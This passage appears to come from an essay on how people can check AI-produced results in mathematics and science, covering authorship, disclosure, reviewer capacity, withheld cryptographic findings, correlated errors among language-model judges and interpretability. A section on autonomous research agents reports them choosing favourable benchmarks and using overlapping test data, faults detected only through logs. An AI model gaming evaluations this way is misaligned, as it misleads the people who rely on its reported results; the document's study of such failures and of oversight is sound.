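Mathematicians have tried to write this responsibility into rules. A working group of 16 people published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

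Under the declaration, responsibility for the correctness of a paper and its citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", whatever tools they used. Authors should disclose those tools, follow the principles of open science, and supply formal proofs where feasible. Mathematical organisations should insist on peer-reviewed publication, as the Clay Institute normally does for its prizes. The declaration also treats it as a basic value of mathematics that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument.

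An author's responsibility is less clear when nobody understands the proof. Alpöge could not answer a referee's questions about every step of his proof, but he could take responsibility for the formal statement, running the checks, and withdrawing the result if they failed. That satisfies Peters's condition and is probably enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem.

Most publishers do not accept an AI tool as an author because it cannot take responsibility, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). The post also describes a harder case, OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, a geometry question posed by Paul Erdős. The paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof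 at the end.

That is a fair way to share credit, but a reader who doubts a step does not know whom to ask, and no particular person risks their reputation on it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computing research, would not allow such a byline. Its rules, which Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes, require every author to be an identifiable human and forbid collective authorship.

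András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. People can still be responsible for results if journals separate credit from responsibility, which a byline normally combines. A paper could credit a model with the main idea and name a person who answers for the result.

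Disclosure helps reviewers decide where to look. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) recommends that authors say which model they used, for which theorem or section, and whether it explored ideas, wrote proofs or reviewed them. De Bie also recommends that they disclose any funding or priority access from AI companies.

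Research by autonomous agents needs fuller records. Ziming Luo and colleagues examined two systems that carry out research and write papers, and found faults such as choosing favourable benchmarks and using test data that overlapped with training data. Readers of the finished paper could easily miss these faults, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* therefore proposes that research tools automatically record every prompt, output and decision, and that each paper name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

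### More papers than reviewers can check

These rules work only if someone has time to apply them. De Bie opened all 152 papers posted to a preprint server in two fields of mathematics between 14 and 18 September 2026.

| AI statement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

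The true share of papers with AI-assisted mathematics could be anywhere from 35 per cent, if none of the 85 papers without a statement are included, to (53 + 85)/152, or 91 per cent, if all of them are. Among the 67 papers with a statement, the share is 79 per cent, but authors who used AI may have been more likely to include one.

Other fields show a similar gap. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, cites an analysis of 950,000 papers from 2023 and 2024 that put AI use at 9 to 16 per cent and disclosure below 3 per cent. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. That should reduce the number of papers that leave out any statement about AI use, but it cannot ensure that authors tell the truth.

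Even with perfect disclosure, referees would be scarce. If refereeing a paper carefully takes 20 hours (an invented figure), one person would need about eight years of full-time work to referee the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Volunteers outside the company have taken on some of this work, though OpenAI gets the publicity. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public project in which mathematicians annotate and revise OpenAI's write-ups, many of which have incomplete citations or unclear proofs.

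*The Age of AI Agents* estimates that the gap between what agents produce and what people can verify could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. The estimate assumes that the length of tasks agents can complete will double every four to seven months while people's capacity to check results stays constant. It is shaky because agents that can complete longer tasks do not necessarily produce more results, and programs can do some of the checking, as they do for formal proofs.

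The same paper suggests three levels of review: automated checks for everything, human inspection of a random sample and of anything suspicious, and full review for claims with high stakes. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer inspects 100 at random. The chance of finding at least one error is about

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent,

but on average 99 of the errors will remain. The reviewer can vouch for a low error rate but not for any particular result. That may be enough for a list of compounds to test, but not for a single result that an agency wants to use as the basis for a public decision.

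Asking authors for formal proofs is more promising in mathematics, because it moves most of the work of checking from the referee to the author. The referee still has to read the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

### Developers who vouch for their own results

A developer has a financial interest in how people judge its system. The Leiden working group objected that companies often announce mathematical results in press releases or blog posts, sometimes without a research paper, and do so "on market timelines" before mathematicians can evaluate them.

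A photograph in Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) shows Anthropic celebrating its initial public offering at Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day. The company clearly stood to gain if people believed the result, though the dates do not show that it timed the release for investors. This interest made little difference to the evidence, because people outside the company could run the checks with kernels that Anthropic had not written. The A-Lab team, by contrast, evaluated its own laboratory, and the errors came to light only when other chemists re-examined the data.

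Outsiders cannot always get what they need for such an examination. Bruynseels and colleagues report that DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 without its source code. Researchers worried about depending on a large company and began building more open alternatives. DeepMind released the code six months later.

Developers are also helping to pay for setting the standards for judging their products. Torres reports that the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, has launched a $15 million programme that includes workshops on how to evaluate AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are contributing money, computing power and access to their tools. The foundation runs the programme, and there is no evidence that the companies have influenced its conclusions. But mathematicians who depend on a company for computing power may hesitate to criticise it.

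Ordinary peer review has conflicts of interest too, so keeping developers out of it would not be enough. Torres mentions an audit of half a million papers that found more than 10,000 violations of conflict-of-interest rules. Letting people with no stake in the outcome choose the test cases, as CASP does, would help more. The Leiden working group also wants public laboratories for automated mathematics that do not depend on industry funding.

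### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

An outside check is impossible if the developer keeps the evidence secret. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

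They did say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They urged everyone to adopt those standards quickly, and they plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

That timetable is a good reason to withhold the methods. If the companies published an attack now, criminals could use it while most organisations, including the two that found it, were still replacing their systems. A bank can install a replacement without knowing how the attack works.

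The bank doesn't need much evidence to start the work, either. Under the threshold rule from the section on drugs, a claim needs less evidence when acting on it would do little harm if it were false. Many organisations planned to replace this cryptography anyway because of quantum computers, so replacing it sooner would cost relatively little.

A bank that decides it can safely wait, however, is relying on the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Official statements have not made that assurance easier to judge. As The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. But a separate NSA notice the same day described "a significant threat" to the cryptography that keeps sensitive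 information safe. Both statements could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but outsiders have no evidence to help them decide how long they can wait.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, had argued for careful disclosure the day before the companies' announcement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposed slowing down the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser also co-founded Duality Technologies, an encryption company, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.) If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, secrecy protects people only for a while, and then mainly keeps defenders ignorant of what attackers already know. Others are more likely to find the same weaknesses given that two companies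 found weaknesses separately, although the companies have not said whether theirs were the same.

Anthropic had also published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum cryptography. According to Ben-Sasson, the company had found an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to this work. Cryptographers can judge from the lattice papers how serious that result is, but for the withheld findings they must rely on what the companies and the government say.

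Outsiders could test part of the claim without learning the method. An independent cryptographer could encrypt a random message with an affected system and ask the company to read it. A correct answer would show that the attack works but reveal little about how it works. If a full attack still takes too much computation, the company could demonstrate it on a smaller key, and the cryptographer could estimate how the computation grows with key size. The test would have to be confidential, since naming the system would tell attackers where to look. The public would then be trusting a cryptographer with no stake in either company, who could put their name to the judgement and answer for it.

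## Replication criteria: when agreement between checks is evidence

A cryptographer would have to test the withheld attacks before vouching for them. The value of any second check depends on what it has in common with the first. Agreement between two checks is good evidence if they would have gone wrong in different ways, but if they share a source of error, they can both reach the same wrong conclusion.

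### Three ways to check a result again

Suppose an AI system predicts that a new alloy melts at 900 °C. The easiest check is to run the same program again on the same data. This can expose faulty hardware, corrupted files, results that depend on a random starting value, and reports of a run that never took place. Dozens of people ruled out such problems when they compiled the Riemann hypothesis proof and got the same file. But a bug in the program will usually produce the same wrong answer every time.

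A second team could instead write its own program or train a different model, which would be unlikely to repeat a mistake specific to the first program. But if both systems learned from a handbook that gives the wrong melting point for one ingredient, both may be wrong by about the same amount. Even programs with unrelated bugs can accept the same false result, as two Lean checkers did in July 2026.

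The team could also melt a sample of the alloy. This test doesn't depend on the handbook, unless somebody used the misprinted value to calibrate the thermometer. It covers only one alloy, so it provides little evidence about the system's other predictions. People also have to interpret the measurement, and an assumption can carry over from the prediction to the test, as it did when the A-Lab's software looked for the predicted crystals in its X-ray data.

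Scientists in different fields disagree about which of these checks to call replication. It is more useful to ask what each check shares with the original work.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two checks each miss 1 per cent of false claims. If their errors are independent, one false claim in 10,000 gets past both (0.01 × 0.01). If half of each check's misses are shared, about 50 in 10,000 get past both. A third check with the same blind spot would miss those 50 too.

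Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general rule. If the checks have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation between the checks' errors, ρ, is 0 when the errors are independent and about 0.5 in the example where half the misses are shared. When checks are this accurate, even with a ρ of 0.01, both miss the same false claim about twice as often as independent checks would.

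The share of false claims that both checks miss also cannot exceed the share that the better check misses alone. If one check misses 10 per cent of false claims and the other misses 5 per cent, both will miss 0.5 per cent if their errors are independent, and at most 5 per cent if they are not.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

People increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters how often the two make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

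| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found that the models departed from human ratings in similar ways. In all three tests, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for some models coming from the same company.

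Comparing models with random choice can exaggerate how closely their errors are linked, because people and models alike often favour one wrong option over the others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to err together. But neither point easily explains why a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Anyone who used both models as independent checks would in effect have had only one check.

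Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent if their errors had been independent.

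The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a defensible reading that most people rejected. But Kohli found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on three other sets of questions, including one in which models chose the better of two responses. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended problems in mathematics and programming, all the models failed at once 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as correlations between pairs would predict.

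Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Gorbett and colleagues, who read models' verdicts from their internal activations, did find that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it did not fall when they read the activations another way.

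Those verdicts were wrong about 20 per cent of the time, so two models would often have erred together by chance. Diversity should matter more for better checkers. By the formula above, if each model erred on only 1 per cent of false claims, the same drop in correlation would cut joint misses from 0.37 to 0.27 per cent. That is a useful gain, but the rate would still be 27 times what it would be if the models erred independently.

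Agreement is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. Two checkers that both get a yes-or-no question wrong necessarily agree, but two programs that compute the same 20-digit number are very unlikely to have agreed by accident. Either the number is right or something the programs share caused the same error in both. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves a version of this for a single model that answers the same question in several equivalent forms. A confident false consensus can arise only if the errors concentrate on one wrong answer. The errors usually did concentrate this way, and when a model's most common answer was wrong, it typically made up two-thirds to three-quarters of all the wrong answers.

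### Shared errors that people can detect without the truth

Calculating these error rates for a claim about a machine-made variable requires some other way to find out whether the claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues show what people can still learn without one. They ask two models about a statement and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error.

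Suppose that two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of these, both also accept the true statement, so the error is visible. In the other four, both accept only the false statement, which the test cannot distinguish from accepting only the true one. The test therefore gives a minimum rate of shared error, here 6 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no amount of unlabelled agreement can rule out that everything the models accept is false without some assumption about how the errors arise.

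### When separately trained models converge

If separate networks arrived at the same unnamed variable, people might take this as evidence that the variable corresponds to something in the world. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence among 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins. They fed the same structures to different models and compared which structures each model represented as similar.

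Models given molecules as text had representations partly like those of models given the positions of the atoms. The more accurately a model predicted the energies of materials, the more closely its representations resembled those of the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

Their own results also support a rival explanation. On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data resembled one another more than models with the same design but different data. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly but contained almost the same information, and those with similar designs grouped together. By one measure they agreed more on these molecules than on the familiar materials, so their agreement didn't show that they were right. The materials models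 had also learned from energies calculated with DFT, the approximate method behind GNoME, so they could converge on its errors as easily as on the correct values.

Even if models converged in this way, we could not tell which concepts they use, because they could agree perfectly about which states are similar while using different variables. For example, if we rotate the axes of a graph of position against velocity, we get two new variables, each a mixture of the old ones, but the distance between any two points stays the same.

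In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) compared something closer to theories. They trained networks to predict the motion of simulated springs, pendulums and orbiting bodies. Each network learned a single quantity for each system and calculated the acceleration from how that quantity changes with position and velocity. Two standard quantities in physics can play this role, the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian. For simple systems, the Hamiltonian is kinetic plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian is kinetic minus potential energy.

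The researchers trained 50 networks on each system from different random starting values and found strong correlations between their internal calculations. Some correlation was inevitable, because every successful network had to produce the same accelerations. On the simplest systems, more than 90 per cent of the networks learned something like the Hamiltonian. As the researchers added harder systems, the networks moved towards the Lagrangian, so the early agreement did not show which theory the networks would favour later.

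All the networks had the same design, which limited them to combinations of 172 terms. The data also favoured the Lagrangian, because they recorded position and velocity, whereas the Hamiltonian method needs momentum. When the researchers introduced the harder systems first, the networks relied more on different terms. Fu and colleagues showed that random starting values make little difference to the theory a network of this design learns, but they did not test whether another design or other data would lead to the same theory.

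The flood agency would face the same difficulty with q. Ten networks trained on the same gauge readings might all discover q because they had all learned from a river without a dam. It would be much better evidence if a network trained on satellite images of other rivers found a quantity that rose and fell with q.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Some answers are so easy to check that a second model doesn't need to confirm them. In October 2026, Claude found one that people had sought for years without success.

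Elliptic-curve cryptography is commonly used for digital signatures. The American standard adopted in 2000 lists a set of curves, most of them with a "seed", a 20-byte string from which a public procedure calculates part of the curve. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to produce weak curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the favourite theory, that an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas made the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

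Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude worked out in less than half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote a separate program to test this. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the times that produce each seed. For example, if we start the generator at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 and split its output into 20-byte blocks, block 1,842 is the seed for P-256, one of the standard curves.

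This could hardly be a coincidence. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and the deepest match on Valsorda's list is at block 7,026. Trying every second to that depth gives about 4.4 × 10¹¹ blocks, but there are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would turn up among the blocks is therefore about

(4.4 × 10¹¹) / (1.5 × 10⁴⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

Valsorda found matches for five of the standard curves. It doesn't matter how Claude thought of the generator or whether Claude and Valsorda share any biases, because no bias could make the bytes match.

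The check shows where the seeds came from, but not fully how the NSA picked them. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. Two cryptographers had described a way to plant a weakness in the curves by choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable candidates, it would have had only about 2³⁰ choices. That is too few for this method to work, though the check can't rule out a new attack that works on elliptic curves in general.

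If Claude had reported instead that no common generator produces the seeds, Valsorda could not have confirmed it by running one example. Someone would have had to repeat the whole search, and both searches might have missed the right generator. Similarly, a list of coordinates is enough to prove that 593 spheres fit around a central one in dimension 11, but not that 594 don't. People also can't quickly check claims that a drug works or that q precedes floods, because they have to wait for patient outcomes or floods.

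### Judging agents by their answers

When an answer takes a lot of resources to check, people may want to know how the system reached it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran research agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agents had to work out something hidden, such as which metals were dissolved in a simulated sample. They did this by adding chemicals and observing the result, with only a limited amount of the sample to use.

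The researchers labelled each step in the written records of a selection of runs, for instance as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief. They then traced the links between steps to see what the agents did with their evidence.

| What the agent did | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Gathered evidence and ignored it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
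| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the records, although it was also one of the three models under study. On a sample of 25 records, its labels matched those of human experts 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched each other, so its dual role probably did not distort the results much. The records contain only what the agents wrote down, which is a bigger limitation because an agent may use evidence without mentioning it. The three models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

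Ignoring evidence did not always lead to wrong answers. The agents ignored evidence most often on the procedural tasks, in 82 per cent of records, yet the best agents completed some of these tasks almost perfectly. On tasks that required discovering something hidden, the agents ignored evidence in 60 per cent of records, but even the best agent scored below 60 per cent on the hardest versions of two of these tasks. A high score on routine work is therefore poor evidence that an agent will notice when an experiment contradicts it.

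Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that judging agents by outcomes cannot detect these failures of reasoning. This is true of any single correct answer, which may come from a careless process, but repeated outcomes can reveal that a process is unreliable, as they did in this study. On two of the tasks with hidden answers, an agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5 per cent within four to six attempts. (An agent that is right half the time has about a 3 per cent chance of being right five times in a row.) Rerunning an agent is therefore more informative than rerunning a fixed program, since different answers show that at least one run went wrong. Identical answers are weaker evidence, because the agent may overlook the same thing each time.

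An institution that can check every answer, as Valsorda checked the seeds, has little need to read an agent's records. An institution that can check only a few answers should read the records, looking first for results that the agent obtained and then ignored. If an agent had proposed q, the flood agency would want to know whether the agent had found any floods that q failed to predict, and what the agent did next.

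## Interpretability criteria: whether people must understand a result before relying on it

The flood agency might learn from an agent's records that the agent ignored floods that q failed to predict, but it would still not know what q is or why q precedes the other floods. Some scientists and philosophers think that people should understand a result before they accept it. How demanding this requirement is depends on what people have to understand.

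### The system, the route and the result

People might need to understand how the system works and why it tends to be right. They might need to understand the steps that led to a particular result. Or they might need to understand what the result says and why it is true.

People can understand what a result means, why it is true, or how it was reached without understanding the other two. Nobody has followed all of Alpöge's 17-million-line proof, and nobody can yet explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but number theorists know exactly what the hypothesis means. Biologists can explain how rentosertib might slow scarring by blocking the enzyme TNIK, even if they don't know how the software picked that enzyme.

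An AI's reasoning may be unfamiliar even when people can follow it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results they cite. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human ones.

People always need to know what a result says well enough to recognise when it is false, or they cannot test it. The flood agency can do this for the claim that floods tend to follow when q passes 0.8, but not for any claim about what q measures. The four main reasons for requiring fuller understanding are that it exposes errors, shows where a result stops holding, lets the people affected contest the result, and is an aim of science in its own right.

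### Finding errors and limits

People who understand a result can catch an error that would be dangerous to discover by testing, as happened with the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. But reading is often a poor way to find mistakes. Kempe's proof was short and clear, yet no one noticed its flaw for eleven years. Seeing how a model works can even make people worse at correcting it. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions. When the formula made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, the participants who could see it were less able to correct the mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

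The need to find errors is therefore a reason to require that people understand a result only when no better check is available. A proof assistant's kernel is far better than a human reader at finding a gap in a formal proof. But when nobody has tried a medical model on patients, a person who spends an hour reading it may find an error and save lives.

An explanation can also show where a result stops holding, which is why a hydrologist could adjust the ordinary flood forecast for a new dam but could not adjust q. *The Industrialization of Research* lists knowing these limits as an advantage of theories that people can interpret, along with the ability to form new hypotheses by analogy.

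The objection is that people can understand a theory thoroughly without knowing its limits. Physicists could not tell from Newton's theory of gravity that it would fail for Mercury. Astronomers found out in the nineteenth century by measuring the planet's orbit, which turns slightly faster than the theory predicts. With a correct explanation, people can work out which changes matter, so an explanation is most useful when conditions change faster than people can collect new data. A theorem does not need an explanation for this purpose, because its statement lists the conditions under which it holds.

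### Contesting a decision

Residents who have to leave home because of q can reasonably ask why. The computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. In their view, a society that controls nature without understanding it does not really govern itself.

This is too strong, because people do contest results from systems they don't understand. Leeman and colleagues needed the X-ray data to challenge the A-Lab's discoveries, but they didn't need to know how its neural network worked. A resident could also object that eleven of every thirteen alarms are false without knowing what q is.

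The resident would find it harder to challenge a particular alarm. Someone who knew that q depends heavily on one gauge, and that a branch had jammed that gauge on Tuesday, could argue that Tuesday's alarm was worthless. An agency that orders people out of their homes should therefore publish its data and error rates, and it should be able to identify which readings produced each alarm. This requires much less than a full explanation of q, though it may still be difficult to get right.

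### The mathematicians' dispute

Mathematics is a good test of whether understanding is an aim in its own right, because a formal proof already establishes whether a theorem is true and under what conditions, and few theorems impose serious burdens on people, such as having to leave home. If people should still hold back from relying on a verified theorem, the main reason must be that understanding matters for its own sake.

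In September 2026, days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argued that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies often announce solutions too quickly to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

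After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede gave a more philosophical version of the complaint. They argue that proofs justify belief because people can understand and share them. A mathematician can, in principle, check a proof alone and so gain a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's word. Human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but people can find and repair these because they understand the argument. A program can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it.

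This argument, like Tymoczko's demand for surveyability, conflates two things a proof can provide. One is a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, and the other is the ideas that make the theorem true. Checking Alpöge's code with several kernels comes close to providing such a reason, but it doesn't provide the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want both, but the absence of the ideas is no reason to doubt the theorem.

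Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. Kempe's failed proof, for example, had such value because Appel and Haken built on its method a century later.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the medallists' declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11 by taking differences between successive cubes:

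- The cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64, 125.
- The differences between them are 7, 19, 37, 61.
- The differences between those are 12, 18, 24.
- The next differences are 6 and 6.

He found that if you start with nth powers, you always get the constant n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he later met them in class. So he accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve, but he objects to ranking understanding above solutions for everyone. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means of doing so, and he does not want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

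Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, a company with a stake in the matter, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. He therefore argues that building on verified machine proofs adds to their toolkit, and that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury". In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but complains that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, and says it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing it.

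Nguyen is right about individual mathematicians. His comparison works less well for the community, because somebody understood each part of the classification of finite simple groups, while nobody understood some parts of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis when he released it. This difference is a reason to study the proof, but not to avoid using the theorem in the meantime, since avoiding it would not help anyone understand it sooner. If understanding is an aim of mathematics, the community should fund and reward it.

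### Rewarding the digestion of proofs

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides problem-solving into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, checks it and writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it and use it in their own work, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has sped up finding and checking proofs far more than the later stages, so Tao expects a backlog of undigested proofs. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for exposition, refereeing and textbooks.

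An AI-written explanation does not necessarily solve the problem. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found some "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers but called the papers "atrociously written". Tao also worries about writing that is too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step often leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, that show readers where to slow down. A polished AI text may make hard and routine steps look equally easy.

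Tao also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it. This rule is reasonable for a journal but would be bad for releasing code. Luke Sernau and colleagues could shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within five days because Alpöge had released it before he could explain it. Tao seems to allow for such releases, since he lists the Palomar registry of formal proofs among the useful new projects.

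Deciding who deserves credit for explaining a proof may be hard. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that the economist Robin Hanson proposed rewarding people who fill gaps in mathematical understanding, then withdrew the idea within hours after concluding that mathematicians would find such work much harder to judge than proofs of theorems. Philosophers have no agreed measure either. Boston Review describes rival accounts in which understanding a proof means reconstructing its underlying plan, or having the abilities needed to carry out the reasoning.

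Mathematicians can still judge explanations without settling that question. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes defining a "motivated explanation" and giving new ones academic credit comparable to that for proofs. Tao's talk is another practical test, because questions from the audience can expose a speaker who has only memorised the argument. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a group that has more AI-generated solutions than it can digest. The group plans to offer them to researchers who are willing to study them, trace which ideas are new, and present what they have understood in papers and talks.

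### A test of understanding and direction

Heidari and Mohseni offer a test for all of science. Researchers should delegate a task to AI only if two conditions hold:

- **Human understanding.** The scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

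The first condition requires more than reliability. Mathematicians would have to be able to explain a machine-written proof's key ideas, criticise it, reproduce the argument without the machine, and extend its methods to new problems.

Heidari and Mohseni do not forbid people to use results that nobody understands. They distinguish "verified" findings, which have passed accepted checks, from "understood" ones, which people can also explain and contest. Under their proposal, researchers would have to state in a paper whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and whether the paper's own argument relies on a result that nobody can explain. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) calls for similar rules on citing unproved AI guesses. Heidari and Mohseni would also let researchers skip the work of understanding in an emergency, if a democratic process approved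 this, they disclosed it, and they gave priority to explaining the results later.

The labels would take little effort to add and would be useful. If engineers had built q into a design standard for bridges, a label on every paper that relied on it would make an error much easier to trace. Heidari and Mohseni would start by explaining the findings that would do the most harm if they failed and those that many others depend on. But they leave out how likely each finding is to fail. Hundreds of theorems depend on the Riemann hypothesis, but after so many independent checks it is very unlikely to turn out false, so a drug that has passed one small trial may deserve attention first.

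### Explanations that mislead

Requiring an explanation can backfire if the explanation is convincing but wrong. Many methods for explaining an opaque model build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, call such an explanation faithful to the degree that it represents what the original model computes. The explanation cannot be completely faithful, because then the original would no longer be opaque.

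A high rate of agreement between the two models does not show that the explanation is faithful. With the figures from the first section, q raises the alarm on

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 5.9 per cent

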